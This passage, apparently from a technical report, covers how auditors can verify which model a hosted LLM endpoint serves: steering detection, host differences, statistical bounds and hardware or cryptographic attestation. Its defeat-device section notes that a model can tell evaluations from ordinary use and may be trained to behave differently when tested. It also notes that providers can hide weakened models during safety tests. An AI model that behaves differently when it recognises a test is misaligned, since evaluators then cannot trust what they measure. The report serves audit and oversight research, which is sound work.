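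Identity questions are also easy to recognise. Tian trained a simple text classifier on several kinds of audit question, including these. It caught 98% of them and flagged only 1% of real user requests, so a dishonest reseller could easily send just the flagged questions to the genuine model.

### Whether a model can detect steering

A model might be able to report activation steering more easily than its own version, because the added vector changes activations that later layers process. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested nine of its production models for this ability in 2025. Researchers told each model that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. In some trials they added a steering vector for a word such as "bread", and in others they added nothing.

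Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, reporting the injection and naming the right concept about 20% of the time at the most effective layer and strength. Lindsey counted an answer only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, no production model reported one. In one failed trial, a model given a vector for "ocean" denied the steering while showing its effect: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

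An ordinary user wouldn't know what to ask about. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes 20% of the time without steering and 42% of the time with it. A single "yes" therefore means very little without an unsteered copy for comparison. Only 2 of the 50 answers under steering showed signs that the model had detected the injected concept. An auditor with an unsteered copy could distinguish the two rates with about 65 answers from each copy, but this would be an ordinary comparison with a reference, and any other question that steering affects would work as well.

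Other teams have repeated the experiment on open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and found that detection depended heavily on the layer that received the vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma 3 27B in detail. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) steered a Qwen model only while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before questioning the model.

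| Model, without training for the task | Reported an injection when there was one | Reported one when there was none | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 20%, with the concept named | 0 of 100 trials | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
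| Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% at one strength, about 39% at a higher one | 0% | Macar and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3% | 0.2% | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues |

The false-positive rates look very low, but some come from small samples. Zero in 30 trials is consistent with a true rate of nearly 10%. The figures from Lederman and Mahowald also exclude garbled and off-topic answers, which strong steering often produces.

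### What a "yes" might mean

Steering can make a model more likely to say yes whatever the question. Lindsey checked for this with unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yeses. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias, but they did find a bias on stranger questions. At one setting, the steered Qwen model said in 29% of answers that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. The effect remained after these controls only at some layers, where the model said yes most often when asked about its own activations.

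A smaller experiment is less convincing. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it detected an injected thought and, as a control, whether it believed that 1 + 1 = 3. They conclude that the model's "yes" answers reflect real sensitivity to the injection, because the control signal averaged about zero. But the signals for the two questions had a correlation of 0.999 across layers and injection strengths, a pattern that a general push towards "yes" would also produce.

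*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) makes the most damaging criticism. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, without adding a vector to its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both passed the original test, often reported an injection in this condition too. When the team offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell the two cases apart. The paper suggests that the models react to anything unusual. If so, an auditor could get a report of steering that was triggered by the user's own odd request.

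Even models that can answer such questions rarely mention tampering unprompted. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 14 models conversations containing text they hadn't written and asked them to continue. Fewer than 1% of the continuations mentioned tampering. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) changed words in a model's answer as the model was writing it. The next words became less predictable to all 19 models tested, yet almost none reported interference. When a model did mention a changed word, it attributed the word to something innocent, such as a typing error or a joke. Reasoning models did only slightly better with edits to their reasoning. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (2026), they had modest success, and only after a warning that edits were possible.

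### Training a model to report steering

Training can make detection much more reliable. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models with LoRA adapters to report an injected vector and name its concept. They used vectors for 500 concepts at six strengths. In half of the detection examples, the model had to name the injected concept. The other half contained a misleading prompt, random noise or no injection, so the model couldn't succeed by always saying yes. The team tested each model on 121 new concepts.

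| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Named the concept after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models reported an injection in the main test's clean trials. In a separate test on Gemma that varied which token received the vector, the false-positive rate was 4% to 6%.

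Fonseca Rivera and Africa found no small group of components responsible for detection in Gemma. Instead, the layers after the injection gradually turn the vectors for different concepts towards one shared direction, which the model converts into a report. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Similarity to the shared direction rose from about 0.2 at the injection layer to about 0.75 at the last layer. The change is regular enough to predict with a simple formula:

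Δ = Av + b

Here v is the injected vector, Δ is its predicted effect at the last layer, and A and b are a matrix and an offset fitted to other concepts. To test whether this effect causes the report, the team added Δ directly at the last layer. The probability of a report was 0.503, almost the same as with ordinary steering (0.502). Adding v itself at the last layer gave only 0.326.

The trained detector recognises vectors in some directions and misses others. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of vectors computed by methods whose results pointed roughly the same way as the training vectors, but 1% to 9% of those from three methods that gave quite different directions. A provider could therefore escape detection, even by accident, by computing its vectors differently.

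Detecting steering also didn't help the models resist it. The team steered five models towards wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and all five gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14% to 40%. This is partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer clearly. The models' reports of being steered also seem to come from a separate process that doesn't correct the answer.

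The training had other drawbacks. Gemma's MMLU score fell from 74% to 51%, and its score on school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 13%. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%. Weakening Gemma's adapter slightly preserved detection and recovered some of the lost ability, but a provider would have little commercial reason to accept a less capable model in exchange for detection.

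### Why the answer tells an outsider little

The provider's training largely determines whether a model reports steering. Macar and colleagues followed the open-weight model OLMo through its training stages. Early versions often reported steering that hadn't happened. Detection became reliable only with preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones. In Gemma, they found features that make the model answer "no" by default. Steering has to suppress these features before the model answers "yes". Removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a trained vector raised detection by about 75 percentage points.

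The same tools can suppress a model's report that it has been altered. Macar and colleagues left the steering on but reset the "no" features to their normal values, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Prompts also have large effects. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B a document explaining how a model might detect an injection, its probability of reporting one rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. The same document lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%. A provider that controls the system prompt could therefore change the model's answer without modifying its weights.

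If the provider steers only certain requests, it probably won't steer a question about steering. A user could instead ask immediately after a suspicious answer, in the same conversation. The experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggests that a trace of the steering could survive, because their model detected steering that had already stopped. But that trace was in the activations stored from the earlier turn, and it disappears if the server reprocesses the conversation without steering.

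A "yes" from the model wouldn't identify the kind of change. In some trials, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered their model but told it that they had fine-tuned its weights. It did about as well as when they described the steering correctly. Models can sometimes describe behaviour they acquired through fine-tuning, but *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier work in which this ability weakened when the behaviour depended on a trigger. If the provider has substituted a different model, its activations may be normal for that model, leaving nothing unusual for it to detect.

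### What an evaluator with inside access could do

An evaluator who can read a model's activations doesn't have to rely on its answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. When the model was steered, the probability of "yes" approached 100% a few layers before the end, then fell sharply in the final two or three. An evaluator could see that signal even when the model's final answer was "no".

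A trained classifier can work better than asking the model. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) gave OLMo 3 32B nine sentences and added a vector to the activations of one. The finished base model identified the altered sentence 89.6% of the time, while a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, did so 99.1% of the time. Early in training, when the model still performed at chance, the probe was already right 98.3% of the time. It also did better than chance on a network with random weights. A probe can therefore detect the change even if the provider hasn't taught the model to report it. But the added vector was four times as large as a typical activation, so these results may not apply to the gentler steering a commercial provider would want.

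To build such a probe, the evaluator needs examples with and without known injections, and permission to create them. The evaluator could then use the probe to check whether a provider had steered the model during a test of dangerous abilities. Secretly weakening the model during such a test would make it look safer than it is. The evaluator would still have to trust that the activations came from the same run as the answers.

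Training the model to report steering could help an evaluator who sees only text, provided the evaluator can have test vectors injected to measure how often the model reports them. But in *Steering Awareness*, the training changed the models' abilities and refusals so much that results from a copy trained this way might not apply to the public model. The training could also interfere with evaluations that use steering to stop a model from behaving as though it is being tested. Fonseca Rivera and Africa warn that a model able to detect the steering could change its behaviour in response.

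## What a positive or negative result proves

A test can report a change by chance, and how likely an alarm is to be false depends on how common real changes are as well as on the test. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hosts serve something other than the model they advertise. A test with 80% power flags 40 of those 50, and with a 5% false-alarm rate it also flags about 48 of the other 950, so more than half of the alarms are false. If the auditor retests every flagged host with fresh samples, about 32 of the 40 and 2 of the 48 are flagged again. Retesting helps only with false alarms that are due to chance, so it won't clear a host that runs the right weights but consistently differs from the reference.

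### Innocent causes of a real difference

The program that runs a model can change its answers considerably. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open-weight models in five such programs and in a reference implementation, with the same 16-bit weights, the same type of GPU and greedy decoding. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems in the reference implementation but 61.9% in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. On a set of science questions, its answers in Ollama were on average more than 9,000 tokens shorter. An auditor who saw such differences on a commercial endpoint could easily conclude that the host was cutting the model's reasoning short to save money.

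Two of Ollama's defaults explain most of the gap. It put an extra start-of-text token in front of the prompt, even when set to send the prompt unchanged, and it applied a penalty that discourages repetition. Removing the token raised the mathematics score by 7.4 points, and turning off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Smaller differences remained after Pape and colleagues matched prompts and settings. Turning off prefix caching, which reuses earlier work on the start of a prompt, raised the same model's science score by 3.5 points (seven of 198 questions) in one program and lowered it by half a point in another.

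Sometimes the error is in the auditor's own records. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of tool request to four serving programs. Ollama rejected the request for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 before running either model, while llama.cpp ran the same weights without an error. With default settings, vLLM refused the request, and SGLang accepted it but returned the tool call as ordinary text. The test software recorded Ollama's rejections as answers, so a simple count would have scored both models at 0%.

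Hosts also accept different amounts of text. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025 and found that hosts' prices for a model were often similar, while context length, speed and error handling varied more. If a serving stack silently drops the part of a request that exceeds its limit, the model answers without that text and appears forgetful.

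Differences between hosts are normal. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared 15 pairs of hosts offering the same open-weight model and could tell the two hosts apart in 14 pairs. It attributes the differences to quantization and low-level arithmetic rather than to swapped models. A difference between two hosts is therefore very weak evidence that either one has substituted another model.

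An auditor should first check the causes that are easy to test and can have large effects. The auditor can check hardware late, because Pape and colleagues found similar gaps between programs on a second type of GPU.

| Order | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faulty test records | Read the raw responses, and count errors, retries and cut-off answers separately |
| 2 | Prompt template or hidden instructions | Compare the reported input token count with the count for the official template, and read the host's documentation |
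| 3 | Sampling defaults | Set temperature, cut-offs and penalties explicitly, and check that the endpoint obeys them |
| 4 | Context or output limits | Repeat with short prompts, and ask about a fact at the start of a long one |
| 5 | Inference software | Run the reference in two or three common programs and measure how much its answers vary |
| 6 | Hardware and batching | Repeat at quiet and busy times, and run the reference on another type of GPU |

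For the third step, *API-TAIL* compares the first 16 tokens of answers to 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1. If the answers are no more varied at 1 than at 0, the endpoint is probably ignoring the temperature setting. This matters because one Gemma host that ignored it failed 13% of audits with long answers, compared with at most 7% for ordinary hosts.

Hidden instructions and lower precision are innocent explanations for a difference only if the auditor has decided to allow them. If a difference remains after all six checks, something else has probably changed, but the auditor still doesn't know what.

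### Why detecting a difference does not identify its cause

Camargo's proof, mentioned in the first section, shows that outputs alone cannot distinguish an adjusted model from one with different weights. It has three steps. For a given context, let P(w) be the probability that the original weights give to token w at temperature 1, and let Q(w) be the probability that customers observe. P(w) must be above zero wherever Q(w) is. This nearly always holds for models with the same vocabulary, because softmax gives every token some probability.

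1. The provider adds s(w) = ln(Q(w) / P(w)) to the logit of each token, and blocks any token for which Q(w) is zero.
2. The new probabilities are proportional to P(w) × exp(s(w)) = P(w) × Q(w) / P(w) = Q(w).
3. The values of Q(w) already add up to 1, so the adjusted model serves exactly Q.

A second provider could train a model whose weights produce Q directly and serve it without adjustment. In the database example, the original weights give "PostgreSQL" a logit of 2 and "MySQL" a logit of 1, for probabilities of 73% and 27%. To make "MySQL" appear 60% of the time, the first provider subtracts 0.60 from the "PostgreSQL" logit and adds 0.80 to the "MySQL" logit, which gives 1.40 and 1.80. The second provider fine-tunes the weights to produce those logits directly. Both endpoints answer "MySQL" 60% of the time, and a tester with a million answers from each could not tell which provider had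 changed the weights. A hidden instruction could also produce the 60% rate.

Some explanations are still more likely than others. To imitate another model in every context, a provider would need to know Q in every context, which usually means running the other model. If a reseller's endpoint gives different answers to half of a set of factual questions, the reseller is much more likely to be running a cheaper model than making thousands of separate logit adjustments. The auditor can report the cheaper model as a judgement, but the answers don't prove it.

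### Evidence that can narrow the causes

Logprobs can help if the auditor can get enough of them. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) uses the fact that a model's last layer turns a few thousand activations into logits for perhaps 100,000 tokens. The logits can therefore vary only within a small subspace, which depends on that layer's weights. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the likely cause is a new hidden prompt or fine-tuning that left the last layer alone. If the subspace changes too, the provider has probably fine-tuned the whole model or replaced it. Steering an earlier layer would leave the subspace unchanged, while raising the logits of a few chosen tokens would usually push the output outside it. A provider that reproduced another model's probabilities perfectly would also reproduce its subspace, so Camargo's result still holds.

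*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a stricter version of this check. Most models scale their final activations to a fixed length, which places them on a sphere, and the last layer stretches that sphere into an ellipse. One full set of logprobs was enough to distinguish even two successive training versions of the same model. But working out a large closed model's ellipse isn't feasible without the weights, so only the provider or someone it trusts could run the check. Both methods also need logprobs for thousands of tokens at a time, far more than most endpoints return.

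Anyone can measure response timing. *Mirage* (2026) explains that the delay before the first token mostly reflects queueing and prompt processing, while the gaps between later tokens mostly reflect generation speed. A longer initial delay with unchanged gaps suggests a longer hidden prompt, a router or a queue. Changed gaps suggest a different model, precision or hardware. *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used timing to show that seven providers shared stored prompts between customers. Stored prompts get faster responses, so an auditor who sends the same prompt repeatedly may be measuring the cache.

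When the weights are public, an auditor can get more precise evidence from a reference run, which compares the provider's tokens with those a trusted copy would choose. Many samplers add a random number to each logit and pick the token with the highest total. If the auditor knows the random seed, the trusted copy can use the same random numbers. Suppose two tokens have logits of 2 and 1 and random numbers of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the provider should return the first token. If it returned the second, that token's total was 0.2 too low. Rounding causes occasional small shortfalls, but frequent or large ones indicate a different configuration. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider followed the agreed settings, and that its test detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. The auditor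 can look for the cause by repeating the run with a quantized copy, a different temperature or a suspected system prompt and seeing which fits best. Hosts that don't share seeds can still be tested at temperature 0.

Internal records can connect an alarm to a particular software release, and hardware attestation can show which software and weights were running. Records don't always identify the cause quickly. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the effects of the 2025 compiler fault depended on which operations had run just before and on whether debugging tools were on. Engineers could not reproduce the fault on Claude Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. If people with the code and deployment history could not confirm the cause, an outsider with only the model's text output should be very cautious about naming one.

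### What a pass rules out

A result of "no change detected" applies only to the kinds of prompts, the accounts and the dates in the test. For those, the auditor can use it to set an upper limit on how much the model could have changed.

If a provider changes a share f of requests at random, the chance that n random requests include none of the changed ones is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of f at which that chance falls to 5%:

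f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an auditor tests 300 requests and finds none that were changed, the upper bound on the share of changed requests is about 1%. If the true share were 1%, the auditor would have had only a 4.9% chance of finding none.

This assumes the auditor would have recognised every changed answer. If the auditor can recognise only a fraction q of them, the bound becomes roughly 3/(nq), which agrees with a theorem in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* about how many requests an audit needs.

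| Random requests without a detected change | All changed answers recognisable | Half recognisable | One in ten recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.06% | 0.3% |

The auditor can estimate q by running the test on answers from likely substitutes, but the estimate applies only to those substitutes. If one odd answer in 300 raises an alarm, the test must define "odd" strictly enough that the genuine model gives such an answer at most about once in 6,000 requests. Otherwise the false-alarm rate rises above 5%.

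Many changes make answers slightly worse without making any single answer recognisable as the product of a modified model. A negative result then puts a much weaker bound on the share of tasks affected. Suppose the auditor runs 300 random tasks on the endpoint and 300 on a trusted reference, and the model completes 80% in both cases. At 95% confidence, the endpoint's true success rate could still be up to 5.4 percentage points lower than the reference's. If the change lowers the success rate by 20 points on the tasks it affects, it could affect up to 27% of tasks.

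The bound also holds only if requests are independent. If the provider changes the model for selected accounts rather than selected requests, 300 requests from 10 accounts amount to 10 observations. Even if the auditor knew that all 10 were unaffected, up to 26% of similar accounts could be affected. A bound of 1% on all traffic also doesn't rule out a change to every request from a company that sends less than 1% of the traffic.

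Passing a test is evidence only against changes the test could have detected. If an endpoint for Qwen3.8-27B passes *API-TAIL* with long answers, that is strong evidence that a DeepSeek model isn't handling 10% of requests, but no evidence about whether the previous Qwen release from the developer's platform is handling them. A logprob monitor that finds no change may have missed a light LoRA adapter of the kind Chauvin and colleagues found hard to detect.

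### When the provider can recognise a test

A provider that can recognise tests can answer them with the genuine model and give other customers a different one. More tests of the same kind would lower the calculated bound, but the bound would apply only to requests that look like tests.

A provider could pass an audit by using what Ferrara calls a defeat device, a concealed switch that improves test results. Ferrara separates a test's stated criterion from its intended purpose. An audit's stated criterion might be that the answers match the reference, while its purpose is to establish what customers receive. Volkswagen's diesel cars met the stated emissions limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road.

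A safety filter that openly refuses certain requests isn't a defeat device, because the provider has declared it. A model that simply does worse on unfamiliar tasks isn't one either. A difference in behaviour between tests and ordinary use may also come from the model and not the provider. Ferrara cites a 2025 study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with an AUC of 0.83, and argues that training alone can teach a model to behave differently when it recognises an evaluation.

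Unannounced tests that resemble ordinary work reduce this problem. *API-TAIL*, for example, includes real users' chat messages in its prompts. If the provider can't distinguish these requests from a customer's, a pass is also evidence about the model that answers customers. The finding should state this condition as an assumption, because the auditor can't be certain that it holds.

Logs of real use prove more than planned tests, because they record requests the customer sent for its own purposes. An auditor can draw 300 requests at random from a company's October records and check the answers the company received. The bound then applies to that company's October requests, which is usually what the company wants to know. For open-weight models, the auditor can score the stored answers with a local copy if the logs include the full prompts and settings. For closed models, the auditor has no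 local copy, but complaints and logs can still help locate a problem. Anthropic says users' reports of specific changes helped it isolate the 2025 bugs.

### Wording an audit finding

Pape and colleagues recommend recording the provider, the exact model name, the date, every API setting and any version identifier the service returns. For a gateway, they also recommend recording which host answered each request and whether the gateway retried it or fell back to another host. A report of a finding should also include the reference used for comparison, the innocent causes the auditor checked, and the size of change the test could detect. The details in these two examples are invented.

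A finding after an alarm could read:

From 3 to 10 November 2026, the auditor sent 1,000 requests from two accounts to Host A's endpoint for Model B, at temperature 1 with no system prompt. The answers differed from those of a local copy of the published 16-bit weights (p = 0.001). A second test with 1,000 new requests gave the same result (p = 0.003). The difference remained after the auditor matched the prompt template and sampling settings, and it was larger than any difference between three common inference programs running the local copy. These results show that the endpoint did not behave like the local copy, but not whether the cause was different weights, lower precision, a hidden instruction or something else, or whether the change was deliberate. Host A had not replied to questions by 20 November.

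A finding after a pass could read:

The auditor checked the answers Host A had given to 600 requests drawn at random from Customer C's October 2026 logs. None met the auditor's preset criterion for a substituted answer. In trials, that criterion caught about half of the answers from Models D and E. If substitution occurred independently across requests, Models D and E together answered less than about 1% of Customer C's October requests, at 95% confidence. This result does not cover other customers, other months, other substitutes or changes too small for the criterion to catch.

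## What a provider can prove and what it can disclose

Tests from outside can show that an endpoint differs from a reference, but they rarely show why. The provider could usually find the answer in its own records, but a customer who already suspects the provider has little reason to believe it. Trusted hardware, cryptographic proofs and recomputation can each back up some of a provider's claims about its serving stack. For the other claims, customers depend on disclosure, inspection and the law.

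### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read or alter what runs inside it. Newer server processors from Intel and AMD can run a whole virtual machine in a TEE, and Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs extend the protection to GPU memory. The hardware can also sign a statement about the software it has loaded, which is called attestation.

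Attestation relies on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and changing a single weight in the file produces a completely different string. Cai and colleagues describe how to build a model endpoint on this principle:

1. The provider starts the virtual machine, and the hardware hashes the core of the operating system, the start-up files and the start-up command. The result is the measurement.
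2. A start-up program checks the disk that holds the rest of the software, including the program that runs the model.
3. That program hashes the weights and compares the result with the hash it expects for the model's name.
4. It creates a pair of keys for secure connections and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
5. The processor signs a report that links the measurement to the public key. The signature traces back to the processor's manufacturer.
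6. Before sending a prompt, the customer's software checks the signature, the measurement and the key used for the connection.

Without the check on the key, a provider could show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another. The inference software has to be open source so that outsiders can work out which measurement to expect, but the weights can stay private.

Cai and colleagues measured the overhead by running Llama-3 8B on one H100 GPU.

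| | Without TEE | With TEE | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Time to first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second, 1 request | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

Commercial providers serve many requests at once, so the last row is the best guide to the overhead they would see. This test did not cover large models spread over many GPUs, where the overhead could be different.

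In the conference version of the paper, Cai and colleagues call software-only checks fundamentally unreliable and recommend TEEs instead. Some tests published since then work better than the ones they tried, but none gives outsiders a trusted copy of a closed model, so the case for hardware is still strong for closed models.

In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for proving answers from closed models, Song (2026) notes that a customer who relies on a TEE has to trust the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from its physical behaviour. Physical attacks are a concern because the provider has physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that taps a server's memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. In some cases it recovered the keys that fully updated machines use to sign their reports, which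 a provider could use to forge a report. Song adds that this kind of attestation does not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips, so a provider that runs one model on several kinds of chip could attest to only some of its service.

### Measuring the whole serving stack

A matching hash of the weights rules out a different weights file and nothing else. The server could load the right file, pass the check, and then apply an adapter, add a steering vector or insert a hidden prompt. Camargo therefore proposes signing several hashes together:

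R = Sign(H(θ), H(I), H(S), H(C), t)

H is the hash function and θ is the weights. I is the set of rules for steering, logit changes and filtering, S is the sampling configuration, C is the serving code, and t is the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Camargo also lists the system prompt and the source of any retrieved text as things to hash.

| What the attestation covers | What the provider could still do |
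|---|---|
| Weights | Add steering, an adapter, a hidden prompt or a logit adjustment |
| Weights and serving code | Switch on any adapter, vector or prompt that the code accepts as a setting |
| Weights, code and all settings | Send the request to another machine before it reaches the TEE, or edit the answer afterwards |
| All of these, with the customer connected directly to the TEE | Anything the measured code and settings allow |

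The last row still allows a conditional change. Suppose the serving code steers the model whenever a request comes from an account on a certain list. Every customer gets the same measurement because the same code serves them all. If the code fetches the list from an outside database, the provider can add an account without changing the measurement.

Somebody has to read the code to find such a rule. Keeping account details out of the TEE would also help. A separate server could check the customer's key and pass on only the encrypted prompt. The program running the model would then have no account name to act on, though it could still react to the prompt's topic.

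Camargo also points out that attestation shows which policy ran but not whether the policy is fair. For example, an instruction to recommend MySQL first can have a valid hash.

### Showing everyone the same version

A provider could run two measured versions of its stack, one with a hidden instruction and one without, and send some customers to each. Both groups would get genuine reports. To rule this out, customers need to know which measurement everyone else is getting.

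Web browsers address a similar problem with public logs of website certificates. A model provider could likewise publish every measurement in a log under the model's name, and customers' software could connect only to machines whose measurements were current entries. The provider could not then give one customer a separate version without listing it publicly. A provider testing two versions on random groups of users would have to list both. Customers would know that two versions existed, but not why they had been given a particular one.

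Such logs usually store their entries in a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single root hash remains. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual hash size. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had saved the root could detect it. The log's operator could still show different logs to different people. To detect this, customers have to compare roots with each other or rely on independent witnesses, who sign a new root only if its log extends the previous one.

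Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, has used a design like this since 2024. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in an append-only log, and the phone sends requests only to servers running software listed there. Apple built the system to protect privacy rather than to prove which model answered, but it shows that the approach can work on a large scale. One weakness is that Apple also writes the software that checks the servers. Someone who uses a chatbot through the provider's own app likewise relies on the provider's software for the checks, while a developer who uses an API can run them with independent software.

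### Committing to a closed model

A provider can publish the hash of a closed model without revealing anything useful about its weights, because nobody can work backwards from the hash or guess a file of several hundred gigabytes.

A hidden prompt needs more care because it is short. An outsider who suspected the sentence "When several databases would do, recommend MySQL first" could hash it and look for a match. To prevent this, the provider adds a long random number, a salt, before hashing:

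C = H(salt, prompt)

The provider publishes C, a hash of the salt and prompt, and keeps both inputs secret. Later it can show them to an evaluator, who recomputes C. The provider cannot switch to a more harmless-looking prompt then, because finding another salt and prompt with the same hash is not feasible.

For a closed model, a hash shows only that the same name always refers to the same weights. It is much more useful if an outside evaluator computes it during a safety test and publishes it with the results. Customers whose endpoint attests to that hash then know they are using the weights the evaluator tested.

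### Cryptographic proofs

A provider can commit to a model, run it, and produce a cryptographic proof that anyone can check against the commitment without repeating the whole computation. The customer doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, checking it reveals nothing about the weights except that they match the commitment.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype of this kind. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the company released it as open source. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes another system from November 2026, meant for open-weight models. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes less work because it checks only a sample of the computation.

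| System | Model | Cost to the provider | Proof size | Hides the weights | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 71 to 93 times the work of processing a prompt | 18.8 MB | Yes | Song; Solberg |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 41 to 50 times the work of running the model | 135 MiB | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 450 seconds of GPU time | 8 MiB | Intended, but not yet fully proved for this version | Song |
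| Lightweight proof | Llama-2-7B | 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the computation | 3.4 MB | No | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |

Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, or about $16 per million tokens on top of the cost of running the model. That is too expensive for every chat message but affordable for an occasional audit. An older full-proof system, zkLLM, took 388 seconds on Llama-2-7B. The lightweight method is much faster on the same model because each proof covers one path through the network, and it has to include the weights along that path.

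A proof can cover less than a customer would expect. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only that a single token is the model's most likely choice after the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Neither setting checks random sampling, and a reply that the provider cuts short still passes. Sable covers the whole reply, including the sampling and the point where the model stops. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reveal a closed model's weights.

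FlashProve and Sable also require changing the model to a version that works entirely in whole numbers, so that its results are exactly repeatable. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the 16-bit model's top choice of token 86.3% of the time. FlashProve's version differed from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. A provider could therefore prove exactly what it was running and still fail a sensitive comparison with the published weights.

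Song's FlashProve-Next, which is independent of Anthropic despite the name, leaves ordinary serving unchanged. The provider commits to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule. The server records intermediate results as it works, and afterwards the provider proves that a random sample of the steps was correct to within rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is wrong, the chance that k random checks all miss it is:

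(1 − σ)ᵏ

With σ at 0.5 and 105 checks, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, which is tiny even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts. But the system guarantees nothing below the chosen σ, so with the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the limit to 10% takes 691 checks instead of 105 in each of three groups, and the proof then needs about 6.6 times as much computation.

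Song chose the default with cost-cutting providers in mind. A provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets nearly all of the computation wrong, so the checks would catch it. But replacing one brand name with another changes only a few tokens in an answer, and Song lists such small changes among those the system does not prevent. FlashProve-Next also does not cover text from other models, such as external classifiers, unless the provider commits to those models separately.

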